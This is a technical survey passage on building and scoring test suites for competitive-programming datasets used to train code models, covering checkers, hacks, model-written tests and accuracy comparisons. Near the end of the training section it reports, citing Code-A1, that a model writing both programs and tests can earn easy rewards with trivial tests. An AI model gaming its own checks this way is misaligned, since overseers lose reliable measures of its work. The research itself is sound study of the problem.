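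On 1,000 problems with several valid answers, the repaired checkers raised the share of wrong programs that CodeContests+ rejected from 82.1% to 84.0%, and the share of correct programs that it accepted from 95.5% to 96.6%. The original checkers had therefore accepted some wrong programs and rejected some correct ones.

Fu and colleagues report less encouraging results for models working alone. They tested checkers for 700 problems that need one, counting a checker as valid if it passed more than 95% of 100 test cases. Only 334 of the first drafts were valid. After a model reviewed and corrected the drafts, 426 were valid and almost 40% still fell short.

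AutoCode, unlike CodeContests+, also covers interactive problems. Each one needs an interactor, a program that exchanges messages with the submitted solution and then gives a verdict. Zhou and colleagues have a model introduce small mistakes into copies of the reference solution, such as replacing < with ≤. The model also writes three interactors, and the software favors one that accepts the original solution and rejects as many of the altered copies as possible.

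### One problem taken through all three checks

He and colleagues use Codeforces problem 1096A as an example. For each query, the program receives two numbers, l and r, and must print two different numbers, x and y, between l and r, with y divisible by x. A test has up to 1,000 queries, no number exceeds 998,244,353, and the statement guarantees that every query has a solution. For l = 3 and r = 10, the valid answers include 3 6, 3 9 and 4 8.

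The validator has to check the guarantee that every query has a solution, as well as the ranges and the number of lines. Searching for each solution could take far too long, but the search isn't needed. Because x is at least l, y is at least 2l, so a solution exists exactly when 2l is no larger than r.

The check matters because a carelessly written generator would often break the guarantee. If it picked two random numbers and put them in order, about half its queries would have no solution, so only about one in a thousand tests with ten queries would be legal.

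One such illegal query is l = 5 and r = 8. Reference solutions might not reveal the problem, because an obvious method is to print l and 2l without looking at r. Programs that do this would all print 5 10, even though 10 is out of range. Text comparison would then use 5 10 as the expected answer, while a proper checker would fail every program because no valid answer exists.

Comparing the reference solutions' answers on legal queries helps find programs wrongly labeled "correct". Suppose a problem asks for two different integers from l to r, the first of which divides the second. A program that always prints l and r is right for 3 and 6 but wrong for 3 and 10, so it soon disagrees with the others. The comparison has to use the checker rather than match text, because two correct programs can print different answers, such as 3 6 and 3 9.

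The checker confirms that there is one line per query, both numbers are in range, they differ, and the first divides the second. It ignores the reference output. The table shows its verdicts for l = 3 and r = 10, alongside those of a text comparison against "3 6" and two invented checkers with small mistakes.

| Program's output | Text comparison | Correct checker | Checker that allows x = y | Checker with the digit 1 typed for the letter l |
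|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 6 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 3 9 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 3 3 | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| 1 2 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Each mistake lets a worthless program pass the entire suite. One such program prints `l` twice for every query, and the other always prints `1 2`. The sample output in the problem statement would pass all three checkers, so testing them on it would catch neither mistake.

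## Building tests from known wrong programs

A suite can have legal inputs, correct answers and a sound checker and still accept wrong programs, because none of its tests triggers their mistakes. HardTestGen addresses this by using a model to predict how programs might fail. Newer methods start from programs known to be wrong and look for inputs that make them fail. Codeforces contestants have long looked for such inputs to break each other's programs.

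### Hacking on Codeforces

During a Codeforces contest, a contestant can submit a single input, known as a hack, to try to break a rival's program that has already passed the tests in use. The attacker gains points if the input is legal and the program fails on it, but loses points if the program handles it correctly. For example, the Backspace program that only checks whether s ends with t would fail on s = "abc" and t = "a".

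*Codehacks* (Hort and Moonen, 2025) collected these attacks through the site's public data interface. By November 2024, the interface listed 1,002,339 attempts, of which 393,382 had succeeded (39.2%, although the paper gives 42.1%). The paper reports that about three quarters of the successful attacks produced a wrong answer and about a fifth pushed the program over its time limit. Of all attempts, 15.4% used an illegal input, so people also find the constraints hard to follow.

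The dataset contains 288,617 hacks for 5,578 problems, or about 52 per problem. The other 104,765 successful hacks are missing because the interface cuts off long inputs. Hacks against slow programs usually need very long inputs, so the dataset probably lacks many of them.

It also has few of the programs that were hacked. Codeforces bars crawlers from submissions, and Hort and Moonen found only 2,196 hacked programs in an older collection. So for most hacks, a dataset builder has an input that broke a program but can't see the mistake it exposed. Some of the mistakes may also have been easy to find, since the tests used during contests vary in strength.

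In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) examined 345 wrong Codeforces submissions and found 21 with a deliberately planted bug, which gave a wrong answer only if one particular, unlikely number appeared in the input. They suspect that the programmers planted these bugs as bait, since successful hackers earn points. A test that exposes such a bug is useless for catching honest mistakes.

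### Showing the model which programs it misjudged

CodeContests has what Codehacks mostly lacks, hundreds of labelled programs per problem. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeContests-O*, use them to correct the tests in a loop:

1. GPT-5 writes a generator, commands and a checker, much as the model does for CodeContests+.
2. The software runs the tests on the labelled programs, which number 309 correct and 594 wrong ones for an average problem.
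3. The model receives a report of the correct programs that failed, the wrong programs that passed, and any crashes.
4. The model looks for the cause of each error. It then edits the faulty lines of the generator, replaces weak commands and adds new ones.
5. The loop ends when the suite accepts at least 95% of the correct programs and rejects at least 90% of the wrong ones, or after three rounds of changes.

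Suppose the report for Backspace includes a wrong program that prints YES whenever the letters of t appear in s in the right order. This program ignores that a backspace takes the place of one letter and deletes another. Given "ab" and "a", it prints YES, but the typist can only produce "ab", "b" or nothing. Once the model identifies the mistake, it can add a command that generates many such pairs.

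The three rounds raised the average TPR from 86.0% to 89.4% and the average TNR from 89.4% to 90.9%. Most of the suites' accuracy therefore came from GPT-5's first draft, which it wrote before seeing any misjudged programs. The final TPR is below the 95% target, so on some problems the loop reached its round limit before meeting the target.

The loop also depends on the labels being correct. A program labelled correct may contain the 32-bit overflow described earlier. If a new test has a large total, the program fails, and the report lists it as a correct program that the suite wrongly rejected. The easiest way to reach the target is then to remove the test, even though it was a good one.

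### Writing wrong programs on purpose

A model can supply the wrong programs too. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, call their method RobustTests and apply it to CodeContests+:

1. Kimi-K2, an open model, receives a problem with a correct solution and writes faulty Python programs. It gets three different prompts, three times each. They ask for programs that fail on edge cases, on rarely used paths through the code, or on special inputs.
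2. The software runs each program on the existing tests and keeps it only if it passes some and fails others.
3. If several programs fail exactly the same tests, the software keeps one of them.
4. The model sees the remaining programs in batches and writes tests that the correct solution passes and at least one faulty program fails.
5. A validator removes illegal inputs from the old and new tests together. The correct solution recomputes the outputs, and the software drops every test that catches none of the faulty programs.
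6. A clustering step, described below, selects a small and varied set from what is left.

Step 2 removes hopeless programs, but it also removes the most interesting ones, which are faulty programs that pass every existing test and so look correct. Only programs that the old suite already rejects guide the new tests. These tests can still catch other programs with related bugs, but the method can't directly identify what the old suite misses.

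Zhang and colleagues follow one AtCoder problem through all the steps. The input describes a tree and gives, for each point, the sum of its distances to all the others. The program must recover the length of every edge. The problem had 177 existing tests, and the model wrote 75 more to break 12 faulty programs. Of these 252 tests, the validator rejected two and another two caught nothing, which left 248, and the final suite has 40.

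The same example shows how illegal tests get through. The statement promises that every length is a whole number. If an edge separates k of the n points from the rest, the sums at its two ends differ by

length × |n − 2k|.

One of the new tests in the paper is a chain of six points with the sums 15, 12, 9, 9, 12 and 15. The first edge separates one point from five, so the difference between the first two sums, 3, must be four times its length. The length would then be 0.75, which makes the test illegal, yet Zhang and colleagues present it as a typical product of the method. They do print a chain of eight points with the same fault as an example of what their validator misses.

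Across about 3,300 problems, the validator rejected around 30% of the generated tests, and a manual inspection found that about 10% of those it accepted were also illegal. At that rate, a suite of 40 tests contains about four illegal ones, so Zhang and colleagues give partial rewards. A program gets 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and otherwise a tenth of the fraction it passes. A correct program that fails four of 40 tests gets 0.09, but that can still be the highest reward in its group if no program passes the whole suite.

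### Attacking one submission at a time

CodeHacker, whose validators and checkers the previous section described, works most like a human hacker. Shi and colleagues found about 6,000 submissions that pass the CodeContests+ suite but failed on the real judge, and used them as targets, so every target is a known false positive.

For each target, a model first looks for the weakness. It can run the program in a sandbox on small inputs, such as a graph of two unconnected points to check whether the program handles disconnected graphs. It can also write short Python scripts, for example to count the steps a loop would take on the largest legal input, or to check whether an intermediate value exceeds 64 bits.

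The attack itself takes one of three forms:

- A stress test uses inputs of extreme size or shape, such as a very lopsided tree.
- A targeted attack has the model write a generator for the weakness it found.
- A hash collision defeats programs that compare strings by their hashes.

The last of these exploits a common shortcut. Comparing long strings letter by letter is slow, so many programs convert each string to a number and compare the numbers. In a typical scheme, the letters have values a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, and the number is

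(a₀ + a₁q + a₂q² + …) mod p,

where q and p are constants in the code. If two different strings give the same number, the program treats them as equal. With a = 0, b = 1, q = 10 and p = 101, the string "bab" gives 1 + 100 = 101, which leaves a remainder of 0, the same as "aaa".

Real programs use much larger constants, but an attacker who can read the code knows them. The attacker can then use lattice reduction, a standard technique from cryptography, to find small differences between letters that cancel out and produce a collision. For smaller values of p, trying random strings is enough. By the birthday paradox, about 1.18 × √p strings give an even chance of a collision, which is about 75,000 strings for p around four billion.

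A hack counts as successful only if the validator accepts the input, the reference solution handles it correctly, and the target fails. Experts checked a random sample of 600 hacks and found all of them valid. The share of targets broken depended heavily on the model:

| Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.83% | 23.76% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 51.40% | not reported |
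| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 38.37% | 20.06% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 35.65% | not reported |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.64% | 10.00% |

The surrounding tools made less difference. With GPT-5-Mini, removing the analysis step lowered the success rate from 51.40% to 49.86%, and removing the stress tests lowered it to 50.12%. Removing the loop that lets the model correct a failed attempt lowered it the most, to 46.60%. Hash attacks applied to only about 0.4% of submissions but worked on all of them.

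### How well models expose a given bug

Compared with earlier benchmarks, these rates suggest rapid progress, though the tasks differ. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* introduced TestCase-Eval in June 2025, with 500 Codeforces problems and 200 wrong submissions for each. In one task, a model is given a problem and a wrong program and has one attempt to write an input that makes the program fail. The best of 19 models, Qwen3-32B, succeeded 43.8% of the time, and GPT-4.1 succeeded 36.5% of the time. Two strong human contestants averaged 93.3% on a sample of 20 problems.

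Slow programs were especially hard to expose. Qwen3-32B exposed 52.2% of the programs that gave wrong answers but only 21.2% of those that exceeded the time limit.

A second task, in which the models wrote inputs from the problem statement alone, suggests that they made little use of the wrong program when they were shown it. Qwen3-32B's first input caught 50.8% of the wrong programs in this task, more than when it was targeting a particular one. The human experts caught 56.2% without seeing the program and 93.3% with it. The comparison is rough because the two tasks used different selections of programs, but the gap between people and models is very large.

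Sinha and colleagues had set a harder test in February 2025. They preferred submissions that had passed all the setters' tests before someone hacked them, and they removed any that random inputs could break. Models could write a program to produce the input, which made large inputs possible. OpenAI's o3-mini had a contest rating that implied it could solve nearly half the problems, but it broke only about 9% of the 324 submissions, and showing it a correct solution hardly helped.

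CodeHacker (2026) provides the main newer results. It allows several attempts and supplies tools, so its results aren't directly comparable with TestCase-Eval's. Even with this extra help, Qwen3-32B scored only 23.64% on CodeHacker's targets, compared with 43.8% on TestCase-Eval's. CodeHacker's targets are evidently harder, which makes DeepSeek V3.2's 64.83% on them more impressive. The strongest models in the CodeHacker comparison date from the second half of 2025, and today's best would probably do better.

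### Training a model to write tests

Researchers can train a model to find bugs instead of prompting a general one. In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a single model to solve problems and to write tests for its own solutions. Each test consists of an input and its expected output.

The obvious reward would be 1 for a test that a correct solution passes and a wrong program fails. A small model almost never produces such a test at first, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. The training therefore has two stages:

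1. In the first stage, the model gets a reward if the correct solution prints the output it predicted. It gets nothing for copying a sample test.
2. When about 75% of its tests are right, the second stage begins. The test must now also break a particular wrong program.

The wrong programs come from the model's own recent attempts. A buffer keeps only those from the last few training steps, so the targets change as the model improves. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached the second stage after 200 steps, and the 7-billion-parameter model reached it after 40.

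Xu and colleagues use the finished test writer to choose among several candidate programs. The model writes one test for each candidate, runs every candidate on all the tests and picks the one that passes the most. This selection raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on TACO over a single attempt by 4.3 points before training and 11.3 points after. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems, the gain fell from 14.5 points to 11.8 after training, but the final score was higher because the model had also become better at solving problems.

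They also derive a limit on the risk of choosing a wrong program. Let α be the chance that a test has a wrong expected output, and δ the chance that a test is right and breaks a given wrong program. If at least one of N candidates is correct and the K tests are independent, the risk is at most

(N − 1) × e^(−K(δ − α)²/2).

The formula explains why both stages should help, since the first lowers α and the second raises δ. But it guarantees little at the scale used on LiveCodeBench. With 32 candidates and 32 tests, it gives a limit below 100% only if δ exceeds α by more than 0.46.

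The method has two gaps as a source of test suites. First, it doesn't train the model to catch slow programs, because the model has to keep tests small enough to write each input and output directly, and the buffer leaves out programs that time out. Second, the reward doesn't include a check that the input is legal, so an illegal input that crashes a wrong program but not the correct one would earn the full reward. *Solvita* trains its attacking agent with a reward that depends partly on the share of inputs that pass a validator.

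Xu and colleagues judge all their model's solutions with the dataset's tests, so the model never earns rewards for passing its own tests. According to *Code-A1* (2026), a model that writes both the program and the tests can earn easy rewards by writing trivial tests if it sees the program while writing them. If it can't see the program, its tests are too general to find specific bugs. *Code-A1* uses two models with opposite goals, rewarding one for passing tests and the other for exposing faults.

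### Running fewer tests

Methods that add tests for each new bug soon produce large suites, and the software runs them constantly during reinforcement learning. The training run described earlier has 26,600 problems and 16 programs for each, so one pass needs about 43 million test runs with 100 tests per suite, or 8.5 million with 20. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the software can stop at a program's first failure, but partial rewards require it to run every test.

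Many tests are redundant because they catch the same programs. The table shows four Backspace tests and three wrong programs: one that checks whether s ends with t, one that looks for the letters of t in order, and the slow one that fills in a table.

| Test | Right answer | Checks the ending | Looks for letters in order | Fills in a table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "abc", "a" | YES | Caught | Passes | Passes |
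| "abcde", "a" | YES | Caught | Passes | Passes |
| "ab", "a" | NO | Passes | Caught | Passes |
| Two random strings of 100,000 letters | NO | Passes | Passes | Caught |

The first two tests have identical results, so removing either one loses nothing against these three programs.

*How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) works out how far such pruning can go. It turns the results into a table of ones and zeros, with 1 for "caught", and computes the table's rank. The rank, which is three in the example, is the largest number of tests whose results are independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

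A set of that many independent tests catches every program that the full suite catches. The results of all other tests are weighted sums of theirs, so a program with only zeros on the chosen tests has zeros on the rest too. The rank averages about 11 in their benchmark of 877 problems, even after they removed slow programs, very crude ones and problems with little variety in their bugs. A dozen well-chosen tests can therefore catch the same known wrong programs as a much larger official suite.

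Ye and colleagues prune the Themis suites with wrong programs written by models of different sizes. They prompt the models to imitate programmers of different skill, such as an expert who might write an efficient solution or a novice who might write a slow one. They keep the tests that catch these programs, add the longest and shortest inputs, and fill the remaining places at random. They had also tried code coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests execute, but it did not work well for contest problems.

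This cut the suites to about a fifth of their size, or about 20 tests per problem. With the best test-writing model, the share of wrong programs caught fell only from 95.6% to 94.7%. Keeping the longest input helps catch slow programs, but a long input doesn't always make them run slowly, as with the random trees discussed earlier.

RobustTests uses clustering instead. In the AtCoder example, each test becomes a list of 12 ones and zeros that records which of the 12 faulty programs it catches. The K-means algorithm groups similar lists, and the software takes the most typical test from each group in turn until it has 40. Rare patterns are more likely to be kept than in a random selection, because each group supplies one test in the first round, whatever its size.

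### Bugs that are not in the pool

All these methods evaluate a test using the wrong programs already available. Suppose a model in training writes a new Backspace program, which prints YES if s ends with t, either as it stands or after losing its last two letters. The program is right for s = "abc" and t = "a" but wrong for s = "abcde" and t = "a". If the pruning step kept the first test and dropped the second, the new program passes the suite and earns a full reward.

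Small pools miss many bugs. If a bug occurs in a fraction q of wrong programs, a random pool of n programs contains no example of it with probability

(1 − q)^n.

A bug found in 5% of wrong programs has a 54% chance of being absent from all 12 faulty programs in the AtCoder example. An average CodeContests-O problem has 594 wrong submissions, which reduces that chance to practically zero, but a bug found in one wrong program in a thousand still has a 55% chance of being absent from all of them.

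A larger pool doesn't help if it contains the wrong kind of program. The wrong submissions in CodeContests come from people, and He et al. found that wrong programs written by models exceeded the time limit about twice as often. RobustTests uses programs written by a model, but its prompts create a different bias. They give integer overflow as an example of a subtle fault and ask for the programs in Python, whose integers do not overflow.

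The mismatch can grow during reinforcement learning. If the suite rewards a bug that was too rare to appear in the pool, that bug can become frequent later in training.

The published scores are little help in judging this risk because most of them come from the same pool of programs that shaped the tests. Cai and colleagues evaluate CodeContests-O on the programs that supplied its feedback. Ye and colleagues evaluate the pruned Themis suites on wrong programs produced in the same way as those that guided the pruning. Shi and colleagues evaluate the improved suites on a set of submissions that, by their definitions, includes the ones CodeHacker attacks.

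Scores also depend on the mix of bugs, and most wrong submissions repeat a few common mistakes. When Luo and colleagues chose wrong programs that differed from each other as much as possible, the best combination of model and method rejected only about 60%.

A fairer evaluation would use one set of bugs to build the suite and another to score it. *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026) does this for 180 short Python tasks. It selects tests using programs with faults such as altered arithmetic, changed loop bounds or missing filters, then scores them on programs with other kinds of fault, such as altered comparisons and shifted constants. Contest datasets could score their suites on held-out real submissions, or on programs from a model that played no part in building the tests.

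Another approach is to change the tests during training. *ATGen* (2025) does this to train a model that writes tests. After each test, a second model looks for a wrong program that passes it but fails a trusted suite, and that program becomes the next target. In *Code-A1*, the new tests also determine the rewards of the model that writes the programs, so a bug that begins to spread can become a target during training. Both still need a trusted way to tell wrong programs from right ones, which for scraped problems is usually the original judge's verdicts.

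## How accurately rebuilt suites separate right from wrong programs

In their builders' own evaluations, the best rebuilt suites accept roughly 90% or more of correct programs and reject a similar share of wrong ones. These scores depend heavily on which programs the builders try. For example, HardTests rejects far more of the wrong programs written by a small language model than TACO does, but fewer of those written by people.

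### Programs by models and programs by people

The HardTests paper compares its tests with those of TACO and CodeContests on 1,253 problems, 653 from AtCoder and 600 from Codeforces. It uses ten programs per problem from each of three models: Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, its 14B version and GPT-4o. It labels the AtCoder programs by running official tests from a partial archive on GitHub, and the Codeforces programs by submitting a sample of them to the site.

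CodeContests has very few AtCoder problems, and Li and colleagues did not release their mutation software, so He and colleagues rewrote it from the published description. About half of the CodeContests suites in this comparison are therefore reconstructions.

The human programs came from a separate set of 800 Codeforces problems, with ten Python submissions each and the site's verdicts. The table shows precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct, on the hardest problems.

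| Programs written by | TACO | CodeContests | HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 17.83% | 10.81% | 55.88% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 34.07% | 24.14% | 59.68% |
| GPT-4o | 63.31% | 57.66% | 82.37% |
| People | 62.23% | 56.80% | 64.16% |

HardTests has a large lead on the 7B model's programs and a very small one on human-written programs. Averaged over all four difficulty levels, however, TACO leads on human-written programs with 81.47%, compared with 79.08% for HardTests and 77.88% for CodeContests.

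A suite can raise its precision by rejecting more wrong programs or by accepting more correct ones. Recall helps to separate the two effects, because together with precision it gives the number of wrong programs that pass for each correct program in the pool:

FP / (TP + FN) = recall × (1 − precision) / precision.

On the hardest problems, the published figures give these numbers of wrong programs passed per 100 correct programs in the pool:

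| Programs written by | TACO | CodeContests | HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 415 | 825 | 75 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 164 | 310 | 63 |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 67 | 21 |
| People | 45 | 61 | 50 |

TACO passed 5.5 times as many of the 7B model's wrong programs as HardTests did, but slightly fewer of the wrong programs written by people. It passed fewer of these human programs at every difficulty level. However, it failed about a fifth of the correct human programs, while HardTests failed 7%.

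He and colleagues attribute the difference to slow programs, which are about twice as common among models' wrong programs as among people's. In one AtCoder problem, for example, the task is to find the sum of the products of all pairs in a list of up to 200,000 numbers. A fast program can square the total of the list, subtract the sum of the squares, and halve the result. The 7B model's program instead multiplied every pair, which takes 45 multiplications for ten numbers but about 20 billion for 200,000. It passed TACO's small tests and failed HardTests' large random ones.

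In an independent test, Shi and colleagues ran human-written C++ submissions from CodeContests on suites for 2,000 problems, after removing illegal inputs from every suite. On problems with a single valid answer, TACO rejected 83.70% of the wrong programs and HardTests rejected 79.25%. The gap was wider on problems with several valid answers, where TACO rejected 85.48% and HardTests 75.37%. Illegal tests that fail every program therefore can't be the only reason TACO is strict on human programs.

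Two features of the comparison by He and colleagues make its exact figures less certain:

- They submitted half of the Codeforces programs when the three suites disagreed about a problem, but only 5% when the suites agreed. They computed the results from the combined verdicts. Unless they reweighted them, disputed cases count ten times too much, which probably makes all three suites look less accurate than they are.
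- The 7B model solved very few of the hardest problems. The recall figures there are exactly 90%, 95% and 100%, which suggests a pool of perhaps 20 correct programs. If so, HardTests passed about 15 wrong programs, TACO about 83 and CodeContests about 165. The ranking is clear, but a handful of programs could move the 55.88% by several points.

### Scores on old human submissions

The other large evaluations use the submissions that came with CodeContests. Wang and colleagues ran 1.72 million of them, which took more than 300 million program executions on a cluster with 25,000 processor cores. The largest release of CodeContests+ had almost twice as many problems with both a high TPR and a high TNR as the original CodeContests. Much of that improvement came from accepting correct programs, since more than 4,000 of the 10,166 original suites had rejected nearly all the correct programs they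 were given.

Cai and colleagues used far more submissions, about 11 million, to compare their CodeContests-O with earlier datasets:

| Suite, from highest to lowest TNR | TNR | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests-O, final | 90.89% | 89.37% |
| CodeContests-O, first draft | 89.42% | 86.04% |
| CodeContests+ 5x | 89.35% | 83.84% |
| HardTests | 89.17% | 68.06% |
| CodeContests+ 3x | 88.82% | 85.05% |
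| CodeContests+ 1x | 86.03% | 85.68% |
| CodeContests | 81.52% | 85.18% |

The final suites score best on both measures, with about 40 tests per problem compared with 97 in CodeContests+ 5x. But the programs used to compute these scores were also used to guide the tests. CodeContests-O has 11,682 problems with about 903 labelled programs each, or 10.6 million programs in all, which matches the size of the evaluation pool.

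The first draft, which GPT-5 wrote without that feedback, gives a fairer comparison. Its TPR is 2.2 points higher than that of CodeContests+ 5x, and its TNR is the same. Some of the later improvement may not carry over to new programs.

The abstract can make the lead over CodeContests+ look larger than it is. The 9.37% margin it mentions is the difference in TNR from the original CodeContests in the table. The TNR lead over CodeContests+ 5x is 1.54 points.

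The three releases of CodeContests+ also show the effect of running the same generators more often. Going from 25 tests to 97 raised the TNR by 3.3 points and lowered the TPR by 1.8. Each extra test gives a wrong program another chance to fail, but it can also fail a correct program if the test is faulty or the machine is slow.

CodeHacker's attacks produced the largest rise in TNR. Shi and colleagues added the successful hacks to CodeContests+ and measured the suites again on 1,000 problems of each type:

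| Suite | TNR, one valid answer | TNR, several valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 76.33% | 77.69% |
| HardTests | 79.25% | 75.37% |
| TACO | 83.70% | 85.48% |
| CodeContests+ | 85.72% | 84.04% |
| CodeContests+ with hacks | 96.31% | 96.05% |

The hacks removed about three quarters of the false positives and lowered the TPR by less than 0.3 points. CodeHacker had aimed them at wrong programs that CodeContests+ accepted, so the table mostly shows how many of these known false positives the hacks removed.

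Results on programs that CodeHacker never saw give a better idea of how well the hacks catch other bugs. Shi and colleagues had several models solve the problems and judged their programs with and without the hacks. DeepSeek V3.2's success rate fell from 83.3% to 81.6%, so the hacks caught about 2% of the programs that had passed. For Qwen3-32B without reasoning, a weaker model, the rate fell from 51.0% to 47.5%, so the hacks caught about 7%.

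### A test on 41 new Codeforces problems

Unlike these studies, *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* runs the competing methods on problems that the test-writing model could not have seen. It uses 41 Codeforces problems published between 8 March and 7 June 2026, after the January 2026 training cutoff of Claude Opus 4.8, the model that writes the tests.

Several language models made 1,964 attempts at the problems, and 596 of the resulting programs compiled and passed the samples. Of these candidates, 63 proved to be wrong. A program counted as wrong if any of the methods found a legal input on which its output differed from the output that accepted human solutions agreed on. A program did not count as wrong just for being slow.

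The main method is a coding agent, a model that can write and run programs in several steps. It received the problem statement and one correct solution, but not the wrong programs. The researchers also reproduced four other ways of generating tests, using the same model wherever a method needed one. One of the four, EvalPlus, mutates inputs according to their type and was made for short Python tasks. The table shows the average share of the 63 wrong programs that a random selection of each method's inputs caught.

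| Method | 1 input | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 22.3% | 72.9% | 85.3% | 95.2% |
| CodeContests+ | 20.5% | 64.4% | 72.5% | 80.9% |
| EvalPlus-style | 12.3% | 52.0% | 62.5% | 71.1% |
| CodeContests mutation | 7.5% | 33.2% | 40.3% | 50.5% |
| Simple random inputs | 17.5% | 31.6% | 37.7% | 45.3% |

A single random input catches nearly as many wrong programs as a single input from the agent, but further random inputs mostly catch the same programs again. Twenty inputs from the agent catch more wrong programs than 60 inputs from CodeContests+, which catch 82.5% of them.

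With 50 inputs, the agent catches about 60 of the 63 wrong programs and CodeContests+ catches about 51. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.8 to 33.1 percentage points. The interval is wide because the wrong programs come from few problems. In a follow-up with a slightly different pool, 62 wrong programs came from only 19 problems. With 20 inputs, the interval includes zero.

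The 95.2% also overestimates the share of all bugs the agent would catch, because the pool contains only bugs that at least one method found. If another 20 of the 596 programs had bugs that every method missed, the agent would still lead, but its share would fall to about 72% and that of CodeContests+ to about 61%. The agent's own discoveries did not inflate its share, since each of the 63 programs was also caught by at least one other method.

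The reproduced methods differ from the originals. The CodeContests mutations, for example, started from only the sample tests, and the expected outputs came from three solutions instead of 30. The reproduced CodeContests+ has no checkers, but this should matter little because the researchers excluded problems with several valid answers.

The methods used similar numbers of inputs but very different amounts of computation. The agent typically took 30 turns and almost eight minutes per problem, while the CodeContests+ procedure made one model call and up to two retries.

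The follow-up used another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to test how much the agent's way of working mattered. With 50 inputs, a simple agent caught 90.3% of the wrong programs, a single call caught 66.5%, and a mixture of inputs from four calls caught 79.0%. Variety from repeated calls accounts for about half of the agent's advantage over a single call. The rest probably comes from running programs and correcting mistakes, although the agent also had different instructions.

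The CodeContests+ procedure averaged 41.4% with DeepSeek V4 Pro, about half its score with Claude Opus 4.8. The two tests used different protocols, and the results varied widely from run to run, but a dataset's name alone is a poor guide to how well such a method works.

Results differed on older programs written by people. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* also runs suites from five agents on 26,682 submissions that AtCoder had rejected, again counting only wrong answers and crashes. The agents' suites, with up to 50 inputs each, caught between 91.9% and 93.2%, close to the official tests' 93.6%. The official tests fall short of 100% mainly because most of the remaining programs fail them by exceeding the time limit, which doesn't count here.

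Random inputs caught 82.7% of these AtCoder submissions, compared with 45.3% of the wrong programs in the Codeforces test. One likely reason is that the AtCoder pool includes crude programs that would fail even the sample tests, while every program in the Codeforces pool had passed them.

### What stricter tests cost in correct programs

Tests that catch more wrong programs often also reject more correct ones. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* while building DMC-Optim, a dataset that Meta derived from CodeContests to train models to write faster programs. They had a 32-billion-parameter model write up to ten test generators per problem, ran each generator 15 times, and kept the resulting tests only if at least two correct human solutions agreed on all 15 outputs.

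On 257 problems, adding these tests reduced the average share of wrong Python programs that passed from 8.27% to 2.11%, but it also reduced the average share of correct programs that passed from 99.99% to 89.98%. The 99.99% figure is so high because Chambon and colleagues had already discarded "correct" programs that failed the original tests.

The same pattern can have very different causes, as their manual inspection of individual problems shows:

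| Problem | Wrong programs that pass | Correct programs that pass | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | 20.28% → 3.00% | 100% → 80.52% | The original tests missed subtle cases of a hard problem |
| 103 | 32.91% → 0% | 100% → 98.28% | New tests exposed edge cases, and three "correct" programs had bugs |
| 67 | 5.26% → 0% | 100% → 11.76% | Inputs were too large for many correct programs |
| 97 | 27.59% → 0% | 100% → 48.00% | A generated input was illegal |

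On problem 77, 30 of the 154 programs labelled correct failed the new tests. If all 30 really are correct, the stronger suite slightly lowers Youden's index (the TPR plus the TNR minus one), from 0.80 to 0.78, but raises precision from 21% to 59% when one in twenty of a model's programs is correct. A builder who mainly wants to avoid rewarding wrong programs would prefer the stronger suite, even if it rejects some correct ones.

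The 30 programs may not all be correct, however. When a supposedly correct program fails, the test may be illegal, the program may have a bug that the original tests missed, or the problem may allow an answer that the suite does not recognise. Chambon and colleagues could not inspect every failure, so they used fixed rules:

1. Remove a new test if more than 20% of the correct programs exceed the time limit on it.
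2. Remove a new test if more than 40% of the correct programs crash on it or give a wrong answer.
3. Limit these removals to 25% of a problem's new tests for the first rule and 30% of the remaining ones for the second.
4. Drop the whole problem if more than 25% of its correct programs still fail, if fewer than five correct programs remain, or if more than 5% of its wrong programs still pass.

Problem 77 passed these rules. In the full dataset, this stage reduced 3,928 problems to 3,061 and kept 85.1% of the correct programs. Looser limits would have kept more faulty tests, and tighter ones would have removed many of the hard problems that benefit most from better tests.

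The cleaned programs can't be used to score the cleaned suites, because Chambon and colleagues removed correct programs that failed the final tests and wrong programs that passed them. On the remaining programs, the suites would have a TPR and a TNR of 100% by construction. The figures above don't have this problem because they come from before the cleaning.

### Why these scores do not form a ranking

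The same suites get very different scores in different studies:

| Suite | Study | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | Wang and colleagues | at most about 65% | no average given |
| CodeContests | Cai and colleagues | 85.2% | 81.5% |
| CodeContests | Shi and colleagues, one valid answer | 99.0% | 76.3% |
| HardTests | He and colleagues, programs by models | 91.7% to 96.5% | not reported |
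| HardTests | Cai and colleagues | 68.1% | 89.2% |
| HardTests | Shi and colleagues, one valid answer | 98.3% | 79.3% |

If 4,000 of the 10,166 problems have a TPR of at most 0.1, the average TPR across all problems can't exceed 65%, even if every other suite accepts all correct programs.

Much of the disagreement comes from how each team prepared the suites and programs. Wang and colleagues ran the CodeContests suites with their illegal inputs included, while Shi and colleagues removed those inputs before measuring. Cai and colleagues first discarded programs labeled correct that failed the sample tests and wrong programs that crashed on them.

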